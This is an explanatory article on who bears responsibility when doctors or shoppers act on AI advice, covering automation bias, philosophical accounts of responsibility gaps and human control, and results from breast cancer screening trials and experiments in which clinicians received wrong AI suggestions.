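# Who is responsible when a person acts on AI advice: medical diagnosis and online shopping

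## Advice, decision and responsibility

Decision support is software that gives advice or a score but leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious areas on scans and to estimate a patient's risk of disease. Online shops use a form of it called a recommender system, which selects and ranks items to show a person, usually based on past behaviour. The company that designs and supplies the software is its developer, and the hospital, clinic or retailer that uses it is the deployer. A doctor, shopper or employee can then accept a suggestion (act on it) or override it (decide against it). This person's role makes it hard to say who is responsible when someone is harmed.

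In one invented case, a radiologist is reading mammograms (breast X-rays), and the software has drawn a box around a faint shadow on one of them. She takes the shadow for ordinary dense tissue, dismisses the flag and reports the scan as clear. A year later the patient has a tumour in that place. In a second invented case, a man shopping online for a phone charger buys the one the shop's website suggests, without scrolling any further. Within a week it overheats and sets fire to his kitchen.

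The radiologist and the shopper clearly both made decisions, but they were not equally able to prevent the harm. The radiologist had the image and the training to read it, though she may also have had a long queue and a tool that had raised dozens of false flags that day. The shopper had a photograph and a star rating, and he couldn't have learned about the wiring from either. The manufacturer could have known about it, and possibly the shop could have too. People often assume that whoever made the decision must answer for the harm, without asking what that person could have prevented.

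### Four outcomes and an error rate

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or override it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person accepts | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | The radiologist follows a correct flag and finds the cancer; the shopper gets a sound charger | The radiologist dismisses a correct flag; the shopper passes over the sound charger for a worse one |
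| **The advice is wrong** | The radiologist follows a false flag and calls back a healthy woman; the shopper buys the dangerous charger | The radiologist sees that the flag is false; the shopper notices something odd and leaves the charger alone |

The radiologist in the story overrode good advice, and the shopper accepted bad advice. These are opposite mistakes, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Telling people to trust the software more will lead fewer of them to dismiss a correct flag, but more of them to accept a false one.

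In a task with only two possible answers, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", anyone who overrides a wrong answer lands on the right one. So the pair, software and person together, can go wrong in just two ways, and their error rate is a sum:

P(pair wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(accept when wrong) + P(AI right) × P(override when right)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the software is wrong on 10% of scans, and that the person using it accepts 60% of its wrong answers and overrides 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 scans, the software gets 100 wrong, and she accepts 60 of those errors. She also overrides 45 of its 900 right answers. Together they make 105 errors, a rate of 10.5%, which is worse than the software's 10% alone because she corrects 40 errors but adds 45. If she accepted only 40% of the wrong answers, they would make 85 errors, a rate of 8.5%. At this override rate, she improves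 on the software alone only if she accepts fewer than 55% of its wrong answers.

More accurate software is harder for the person to improve on. If the software is wrong in only 2% of cases and she still overrides 5% of its right answers, she wrongly overrides it on 49 scans in 1,000. The software makes only 20 errors for her to catch, so the pair does worse than the software alone even if she catches every one. In practice she would probably learn to override less often, but she might then also look less carefully.

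The formula counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equal errors, though patients would not. It compares a doctor using the software with the software alone, but not with the doctor alone. It also fits shopping only loosely, because a shopper who rejects one bad charger may then pick another bad one.

The result in the example depends mostly on how often people accept wrong advice, which experimenters have measured by deliberately giving doctors bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output too readily and to discount evidence against it, raises that rate. A high rate doesn't prove the bias, since some cases are hard enough that the doctor would have made the same mistake unaided. Identifying the bias therefore requires comparing her conclusion with the one she would have reached without the advice.

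Automation bias can arise even when a person keeps formal authority over a decision, as Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, drawing on earlier work by John Zerilli and colleagues. A hospital can create formal authority with a sentence in a policy, but human oversight, meaning a person's actual ability to check, correct or stop an AI system's output, requires time, training and access to information that doesn't come from the system itself. A radiologist who has a few seconds for each scan is allowed to disagree with the software but has little chance of noticing when it is wrong.

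Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break that ability into two parts. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in, and enough control to do something about it. If either is missing, they warn, an organisation may hand people "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm. One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist reviews each flag, a senior colleague audits the diagnoses, a safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance, and somebody has to set aside time for all this oversight. The most demanding goal they describe is for the overseer to step in on wrong outputs while trusting the right ones, which in the formula means keeping both kinds of error low.

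### Causal, moral, professional and legal responsibility

Arguments about AI advice go wrong when people use "responsible" in different senses. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a philosophy chapter from Cambridge University Press, distinguishes these senses with the example of a scientist carrying a tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye, she stumbles and the poison kills her colleagues, she is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to their deaths. If she drops the tube because she wants them dead, she is also morally responsible, meaning that she is a proper target for blame or punishment. Whether or not an accident happens, she also has duties that come with her position, such as checking the tubes for cracks. The chapter calls this role responsibility. For doctors and pharmacists it is usually called professional responsibility,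 and a professional body can often discipline a member who neglects it.

The radiologist is causally responsible for the missed tumour, since a different report would have led to treatment. She also had a professional duty to examine the shadow carefully. She deserves blame if she failed to do so, but not if she was careful and still got it wrong. The shopper's purchase was also a cause of the fire, but he had no professional duty to inspect chargers, and hardly anyone would blame him.

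According to the chapter, moral responsibility always requires some causal part in the outcome, but that part can be indirect. Someone who gives an order, for example, is responsible for what follows from it. The people responsible therefore also include a manager who sets the number of scans per hour and a developer who decides how many false flags to tolerate.

Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator can impose: compensation, a fine, or sometimes punishment. A person or company can be legally responsible without being morally responsible, or morally responsible without being legally responsible. Under strict liability, as Kiener (2024) explains in *AI and Responsibility*, a person can owe compensation simply for having done a certain act, regardless of their state of mind or how careful they were. A careless company, on the other hand, may pay nothing because the victim can't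 prove that its carelessness caused the harm.

Four legal terms come up again and again in disputes over AI advice. The details vary from country to country.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care. The injured person normally has to prove the duty, the failure, the causal link and the damage, so a bad outcome alone doesn't establish negligence.

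Whether a doctor was at fault depends on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same situation. AI advice makes that standard less certain, because competent doctors have not yet agreed on how much weight to give a finding that an AI flags, and their habits will change as the tools spread.

Product liability is the legal responsibility of a maker or seller for harm that a product causes. A claimant typically has to show that the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. For some claims, they do not have to show that anyone was careless. The tests differ by country and type of claim. Lawyers have argued over whether software is a product and whether an online marketplace is a seller.

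A superseding cause is a later act that breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the harm. Suppose a developer sells a diagnostic tool with a confusing display, and a doctor misreads it. The developer may owe the patient nothing if a court treats the doctor's mistake as a superseding cause, but both may have to pay if the court finds the mistake a foreseeable result of the display. A buyer's own act can raise the same issue, as in the Scott case against Amazon.

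### A gap, a crumple zone and a test for control

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines undermine the ordinary way of assigning responsibility, which is to hold whoever controls a machine responsible for what it does. A manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control and responsibility. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. When a machine changes its own behaviour as it runs, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias calls this lack of a responsible party the responsibility gap.

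One of Matthias's examples is a system that researchers built to find lung cancer cells in microscope images, for places without an experienced pathologist. They made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmers when the system tells a healthy person that she has cancer, because they chose the least harmful kind of error and knew the system's limits beforehand. He also rejects having a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the system is meant for places that have no such expert.

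This argument seems not to apply to decision support in a well-staffed hospital, where an expert is in the room, and much diagnostic software stops learning before it reaches the ward. But two of Matthias's other points still apply. First, nobody can read what a neural network has learned; people can only test it and watch the results. Second, nobody can properly supervise a machine that has better information than they do. A radiologist looking at the same image as the software is fairly well placed to supervise it, but a shopper sees the suggestion and almost nothing of what it is based on, so he is badly placed even though the choice is entirely his.

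Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, shows how a responsibility gap might arise even when a human makes the final decision. In a thought experiment from Kevin Baum and colleagues, a personnel manager named Herbert rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of his company's software. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, Herbert has good grounds to think it fair, and he can't see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert isn't to blame, because he didn't know he was discriminating. Herbert also can't explain the rejection except by saying that the software advised it, and the decision doesn't express any prejudice of his own.

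Kiener objects that AI produces too much responsibility, if anything. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver isn't to blame, but he still owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener's rule is that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. If an autonomous system replaces the driver, the rule applies to many people, including the engineers, testers, display designers and users, and the difficulty is how to deal with so many.

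This is a good reply to anyone who says that nobody has to answer. It is a weaker reply to Matthias, who was worried about blame and liability, because many people can owe explanations without any of them deserving punishment. The two sides also disagree about what counts as an answer. Kozlovski thinks Herbert has none to give, because he can't say why the software advised as it did. Kiener thinks it can be enough for someone to say that they took care, that it went wrong, and that they acknowledge their part, though the rejected applicant may well want more.

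When many people share responsibility, it can also be easy to conclude wrongly that no one is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made things worse. Several parties were responsible, though it was very hard to divide the responsibility among them. Most disputes over a missed tumour or a dangerous product are probably more like the ferry case than the Herbert case.

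Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over a machine takes the blame, which protects the machine's reputation. She uses the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots, confused by many alarms, raised the plane's nose when they needed to lower it. Investigators listed weak training and poor feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

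US aviation law also makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and directly responsible for its operation. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, a failed handover can only be the pilot's failure. Selling a diagnostic tool as "advice only" encourages much the same reasoning about doctors.

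Elish doesn't claim this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had gone through. The public blamed the computer. By the time newspapers reported the story, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and Elish suspects that crumple zones form mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. She studies public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her handful of famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

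A human with the final say may still lack control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take up a question from the debate over autonomous weapons: what real control requires. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls nothing that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for real control.

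The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Good test results don't guarantee this. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies with great success, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A cancer detector that had learned to recognise a particular hospital's scanner would fail in the same way. The condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count, and the two philosophers accept that a system under human control can still serve bad ends. A recommender could respond to a retailer's wish to clear old stock without helping the shopper.

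The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will take responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Everyone acts in good faith, but control is still lost because nobody meets both parts of the condition. The same could happen between an AI developer and a hospital. To prevent this, they argue that users have a duty to find out whether a system will let them do their job properly, and designers have a duty to make it possible to find out.

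Kozlovski notes that the framework is deliberately vague on whether a user only needs to know how a system usually behaves or also needs some grasp of its inner logic. A radiologist can learn how often her software misses small tumours, which may help her decide how far to trust it in general, but she still won't know why it drew a box around a particular shadow.

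## AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden and Germany

Breast cancer screening is probably the best-tested use of AI advice in medicine. Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of healthy women every year or two, and radiologists recall the few who need further tests. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. This is a lot of work, radiologists are in short supply, and nearly all the mammograms are clear.

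Two large studies tested AI in routine screening programmes. MASAI, in Sweden, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. PRAIM, in Germany, covered more than 460,000 women but let radiologists choose when to use the software. In both studies, radiologists could override the software, and it could not recall anyone for further tests by itself.

### From score to recall in the Swedish trial

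The Swedish trial enrolled women at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. After a radiographer took the images, the image archive randomly assigned each examination to be read either with AI or by the usual two radiologists without it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The women and the radiographers didn't know which group an examination was in, but the radiologists did.

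In the AI group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Doctors call this sorting triage. Examinations that scored 9.8 or above, roughly the riskiest 1%, also carried an "extra high risk" flag.

The radiologist could see the score in her worklist before she opened the images, and it stayed on her screen while she read them. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas and gave each one its own score. It hid these marks at first, and radiologists had instructions to read the whole examination before switching them on.

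The radiologist then cleared the woman or recalled her. If she was unsure, she could refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists looked again and decided together. Radiologists were told to recall every woman in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and her co-authors take this as evidence that the radiologist's final decision matters, and that it is demanding because she has to dismiss so many flags.

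The trial's designers wanted the risk score to influence the radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) write that they hoped "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A low score should make a radiologist more willing to dismiss a faint shadow, which means fewer false alarms, while a high score should make her less willing to do so.

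They concluded that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms hadn't changed. This is weak evidence, since the rate could stay the same if false alarms fell among low scores and rose among high ones, and it doesn't count cancers that radiologists overlooked because of a reassuring score. According to Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång's team is testing for the bias directly by running the same software on the control group's scans, to compare how radiologists read low-scoring and high-scoring examinations with and without it.

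### The results per 10,000 women

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted the cancers that were found at screening or in about the two years afterwards. Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with two radiologists and no AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

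The two groups were almost the same size, and scaling the published counts to 10,000 women makes them easier to follow.

| Per 10,000 women screened | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 11,547 | 20,747 |
| Women recalled | 209 | 194 |
| Recalled, and had cancer | 64 | 50 |
| Recalled, but had no cancer | 146 | 145 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 15 | 18 |

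The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 14 more cancers, with about one extra false alarm. Some of the sums are off by one because of rounding.

Even so, about seven in ten of the women recalled in the AI group had no cancer. The share was this high despite a specificity of 98.5% because the disease is rare. Only about 79 of the 10,000 women had a cancer that came to light in the period, and screening caught 64 of those. The radiologists mistakenly recalled 146 of the other 9,921 women, or just under 1.5%. In the control group, about three in four recalled women had no cancer.

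The software's flags were wrong far more often than the radiologists' recalls. Lång and colleagues break down the interim results by score, and 719 women in 10,000 received the top score of 10. The radiologists recalled 104 of those women and found cancer in 52, which leaves 667 with a top score and no cancer found. The software gave its more selective extra-high-risk flag to 123 women, of whom 34 had cancer and 89 did not. The radiologists recalled only 13 of those 89.

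In terms of the error formula for a person working with software, the readers accepted about 15% of the wrong flags, compared with 60% in the invented example. But fourteen of the sixteen readers had spent more than five years in breast imaging, and a clinic with newer staff might do worse.

It is harder to know how often the radiologists overrode a correct flag, because a woman they cleared may have had a cancer that nobody had found yet. In earlier studies of the same version of the software, 45% of the cancers found between screenings had scored 10. If that share held in the trial, about 7 of the 15 such cancers per 10,000 women were in women whom the software had put in its top group and the radiologists had cleared. This is a rough guess, and Lång's team is now reviewing those cases to see which cancers were visible on the original scans.

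Interval cancers are those that appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds, so they are a good measure of whether screening is working. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93, or 12% fewer with AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries *The Lancet*'s announcement, presents the 12% as an established reduction, but the data don't support that.

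Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up in the following two years. Chance may explain some of the gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers must have been slow enough to stay hidden beyond those two years. Some of these would have been caught at the next screening, and finding them early could spare women harsher treatment. Others might never have made them ill, in which case finding them did harm.

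The signs are fairly good, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, most of them small, and there was no rise in the mildest form of early cancer. But every extra cancer raises the measured sensitivity, whether or not finding it was a gain, and we can only know how many were gains after the next round of screening.

### The German safety net

German screening also uses two radiologists, who read each examination independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference that includes a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites added software from the German company Vara. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

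With this software, the number of readers per scan stayed the same. It put a "normal" tag on the scans it rated least suspicious, more than half of the total, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklists. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had made her own assessment. If she judged the scan clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she had to accept or reject the alert. Vara calls this feature the safety net.

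This order shows what the radiologist thought both before and after the advice. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 scans as highly suspicious. The radiologist had judged 2,233 of these scans to be clear, so she saw an alert, which happened for about one in every 117 women. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of these cases (48%). The consensus conferences then recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had breast cancer, 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

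Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be a little too strong. For most women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists was using the software, and the other could have sent the case to the conference anyway. Still, finding 204 cancers from 541 recalls, fewer than three recalls per cancer, is a very good result.

Radiologists found far fewer cancers per recall when they overrode the "normal" tag. They sent 8,032 tagged scans to a conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. These figures make it hard to defend human reading of these scans as a way to reduce the total number of errors, although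 without it the 20 cancers would have been missed at that screening.

The radiologists were already spending less time on scans tagged "normal". Their median reading time was 16 seconds for these scans, 30 seconds for scans with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds for scans in the safety net. Some of that difference must be because clear scans are quicker to read. But 16 seconds leaves little time to reconsider, and the paper acknowledges that the tag may work partly by exploiting automation bias.

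PRAIM's overall result is similar to the Swedish one. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. The evidence is weaker because the study was not randomized. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it let them zoom in on all four images at once. This moved suspicious scans, and therefore cancers, into the comparison group.

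The researchers had to drop their original analysis and reweight the data to make the groups comparable. Before the reweighting, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the reweighting. Its effect is in the expected direction and held up under several checks. The safety-net counts don't depend on the reweighting.

### Thresholds and the missing second reader

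In Sweden the software had its largest effect before any radiologist opened the images, because its score determined how many radiologists would read them. About 92% of the women in the AI group scored below 10, so their scans had one reader instead of the usual two. This was a sensible way to save effort, since radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women in the interim results who scored 1 to 7, roughly one for every 5,000 scans. But if the single reader, who had the final decision on recall, missed a tumour, there was no second reader to catch it.

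Several parties had settled how each scan would be read. The software's scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, and its preset cut-off limited how many marks it displayed. Under the trial's protocol, only examinations that scored 10 got a second reader, and radiologists reading alone needed more than two years' experience. In practice, 7.2% of the local women scored 10 rather than the expected tenth, so about 280 fewer in every 10,000 had two readers. The women could opt out of the trial, and 172 did, but those who stayed didn't know how many people would look at their scans.

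Any such threshold trades one kind of error for another. If a clinic lowers the score at which a second radiologist reads the scan, it pays for more readings and probably catches a few more cancers. Lowering the threshold for alerts produces more false alerts, and radiologists who see many of these may start to dismiss all alerts. Vara set its thresholds using older German scans, aiming to tag 60% of examinations as "normal" and trigger a safety-net alert on 1.5%. The underlying models changed three times during the study.

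In Britain the developer may choose the threshold for each clinic. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of two National Health Service screening centres, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each centre to choose the threshold that best suited that centre's recall rate, and said it would do the same before any real use there. The threshold may later need to change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. A radiologist at one of these sites could not easily notice such a shift from the scans she reads.

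*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan the AI scored above a preset threshold went to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists had judged it clear. Unlike MASAI's triage, which removes a check, this design adds one, but it saves much less work.

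Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening outside trials, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. It quotes Lång as saying that getting started is mostly a matter of connecting the software to existing IT systems. The technical step may well be that easy, but a region also has to decide who can read a mammogram alone, at what AI score, and who checks that the scores still mean the same thing after a software update.

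### Responsibility for a missed cancer

Both studies measured cancers, recalls and workload. Neither examined who would be responsible for a missed cancer, and their outcomes didn't include complaints, legal claims or whom patients blamed. Lång and colleagues call the radiologist's final decision "a practical approach to meeting established medicolegal requirements", and contrast it with the legal uncertainty of letting software read alone. This is a reasonable prediction about the law, but the trial didn't test it. Eisemann and colleagues leave the legal implications of replacing double reading to future guidelines.

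The studies also can't show whether a particular radiologist was careless. German radiologists saw and rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, each of which marked a location on the scan. Researchers have presented mock jurors with much the same situation. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. For any woman who did, the alert would look damning in hindsight. But only about 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, so a competent radiologist could have had good reason to reject it. To judge that, a court would need to know what was visible on the scan and how long the radiologist had to look at it.

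## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

Experimenters can test for automation bias more directly than screening programmes can, because they know which advice is wrong and can choose who receives it. Some write the wrong advice themselves, and others collect cases that a real system got wrong.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In one of the best-known experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories. BI-RADS is a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

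| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the wrongly labelled images. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the wrong suggestions, though, because the researchers didn't have anyone read the images without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. Correct suggestions presumably raised some scores, and some images may have been hard to classify with or without a suggestion.

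A small study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues, published in July 2026, compared the same readers' performance with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined a set of mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The study used errors the tool actually made. In 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis, the tool had missed a cancer, and on those cases the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

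Eye tracking showed that the readers fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for slightly less time. These differences seem too small to explain a 32-point fall. The readers may have looked at much the same things and judged them differently.

In 14 other cases the software had wrongly marked a healthy breast. Unexpectedly, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with its help but only 21% without it. The scores beside the marks may be the reason. On one normal mammogram the software drew three marks and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on that image unaided, but only two did with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Or the readers may just have been less inclined to recall anyone the second time, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms.

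### A language model with planted errors

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six cases from short written descriptions instead of images. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Half of them, chosen at random, received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

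Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5% of cases, and the second did so in 76.1%. Looking at ChatGPT's advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on physicians who read a faulty recommendation was therefore probably larger than the gaps between the group averages.

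With one assumption, these figures fit the error formula from the first section. The second group got 23.9% of its top diagnoses wrong, and half of its advice was wrong. Suppose its physicians did as well as the first group, with 9.5% errors, whenever the advice was right. Then they must have got about 38% of the sabotaged cases wrong:

P(pair wrong) = 0.5 × 0.383 + 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.239

The software alone was wrong half the time, so the physicians improved on it greatly. But no hospital would buy a tool that was wrong that often. If the same physicians used software that erred in only 10% of cases, the formula gives them an error rate of 0.1 × 0.383 + 0.9 × 0.095, or 12.4%, which is worse than the software by itself. The break-even point is a software error rate of about 13%, below which these physicians would, on average, introduce more errors than they corrected.

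This is a rough calculation from a small trial. A case has more than two possible diagnoses, so some of the 38% must be physicians who rejected a wrong suggestion and still got the diagnosis wrong. The trial also had no unaided group, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without AI support. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Together with the Nottingham study, this is fairly good evidence that wrong advice leads people to give up right answers they already had.

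### Anchoring, time pressure and experience

Acceptance is often partial. When the answer is a number, a doctor can move some of the way towards the software's figure, and researchers can measure how far. The pull of a figure that someone has already seen is called anchoring. A common measure of it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

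A doctor who first estimates 20%, sees the software's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a version of this measure with 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The participants assessed 20 images unaided and, at least two weeks later, assessed them again with an AI model's predictions. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, none of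 which the researchers had planted.

On average, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55 in the statistical model). At those weights, a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. The paper uses 25% as the cut-off for one type of DNA sequencing, so a partial shift toward the AI's estimate can change the decision.

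Rosbach and her co-authors point out that it is reasonable to give good independent advice about half the weight. People usually give human advice less, around 30%. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI's figure when it was further from the truth than their own, although they moved less. They seem to have noticed some of the bad advice but not fully disregarded it.

The AI improved the estimates overall. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But a hospital that looked only at average error would miss how often the pathologists gave up a right answer to agree with the AI. At the 25% cut-off, they switched sides to agree with it 67 times, replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38 cases and correcting a mistake in the other 29.

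Rosbach's team reports an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of 560 aided estimates. The rate is hard to interpret. This error can happen only when the AI is wrong and the pathologist had been right. Most of the 560 estimates didn't meet those conditions, so the rate among those that did must be higher than 7%. On the other hand, no group estimated the images twice without AI. Estimates of this kind vary a lot, so some of the 38 may have changed from right to wrong by chance.

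Participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images. They made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under the countdown, off by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4. They also relied on the AI more, at 0.54 on the zero-to-one scale compared with 0.48. Nineteen cases are too few to show that time pressure has no effect on how often these switches happen. A countdown is also unlike the time pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from a pile of samples.

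Participants relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. Confidence may have made them less critical, or they may have felt confident because the software agreed with them. The second possibility is worrying if we rely on doctors to double-check when they feel unsure, because agreement with a wrong prediction would remove their doubt. According to the education review, people also defer more when an output is hard to verify independently, and junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

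### Overriding good advice

An experiment that plants errors in AI advice will mostly find people trusting AI too much, because it mainly gives them chances to accept bad advice. Experiments with generally good advice have found people trusting it too little. Nikhil Agarwal, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports Rajpurkar's account of the work, which involved 227 radiologists. The model was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure and 90% on another, yet the radiologists were, on average, no more accurate when they could see its predictions.

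Rajpurkar attributes this result to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the predictions less weight than they deserved. The effect of AI also varied by case. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and did harm when the model was uncertain. He proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing its prediction only when they are unsure. This would prevent many needless overrides, but it would also remove the doctor who might have caught a mistake in the cases AI reads alone.

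Language models seemed at first to show the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians a set of vignettes and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources only, so access to the model made almost no difference. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%.

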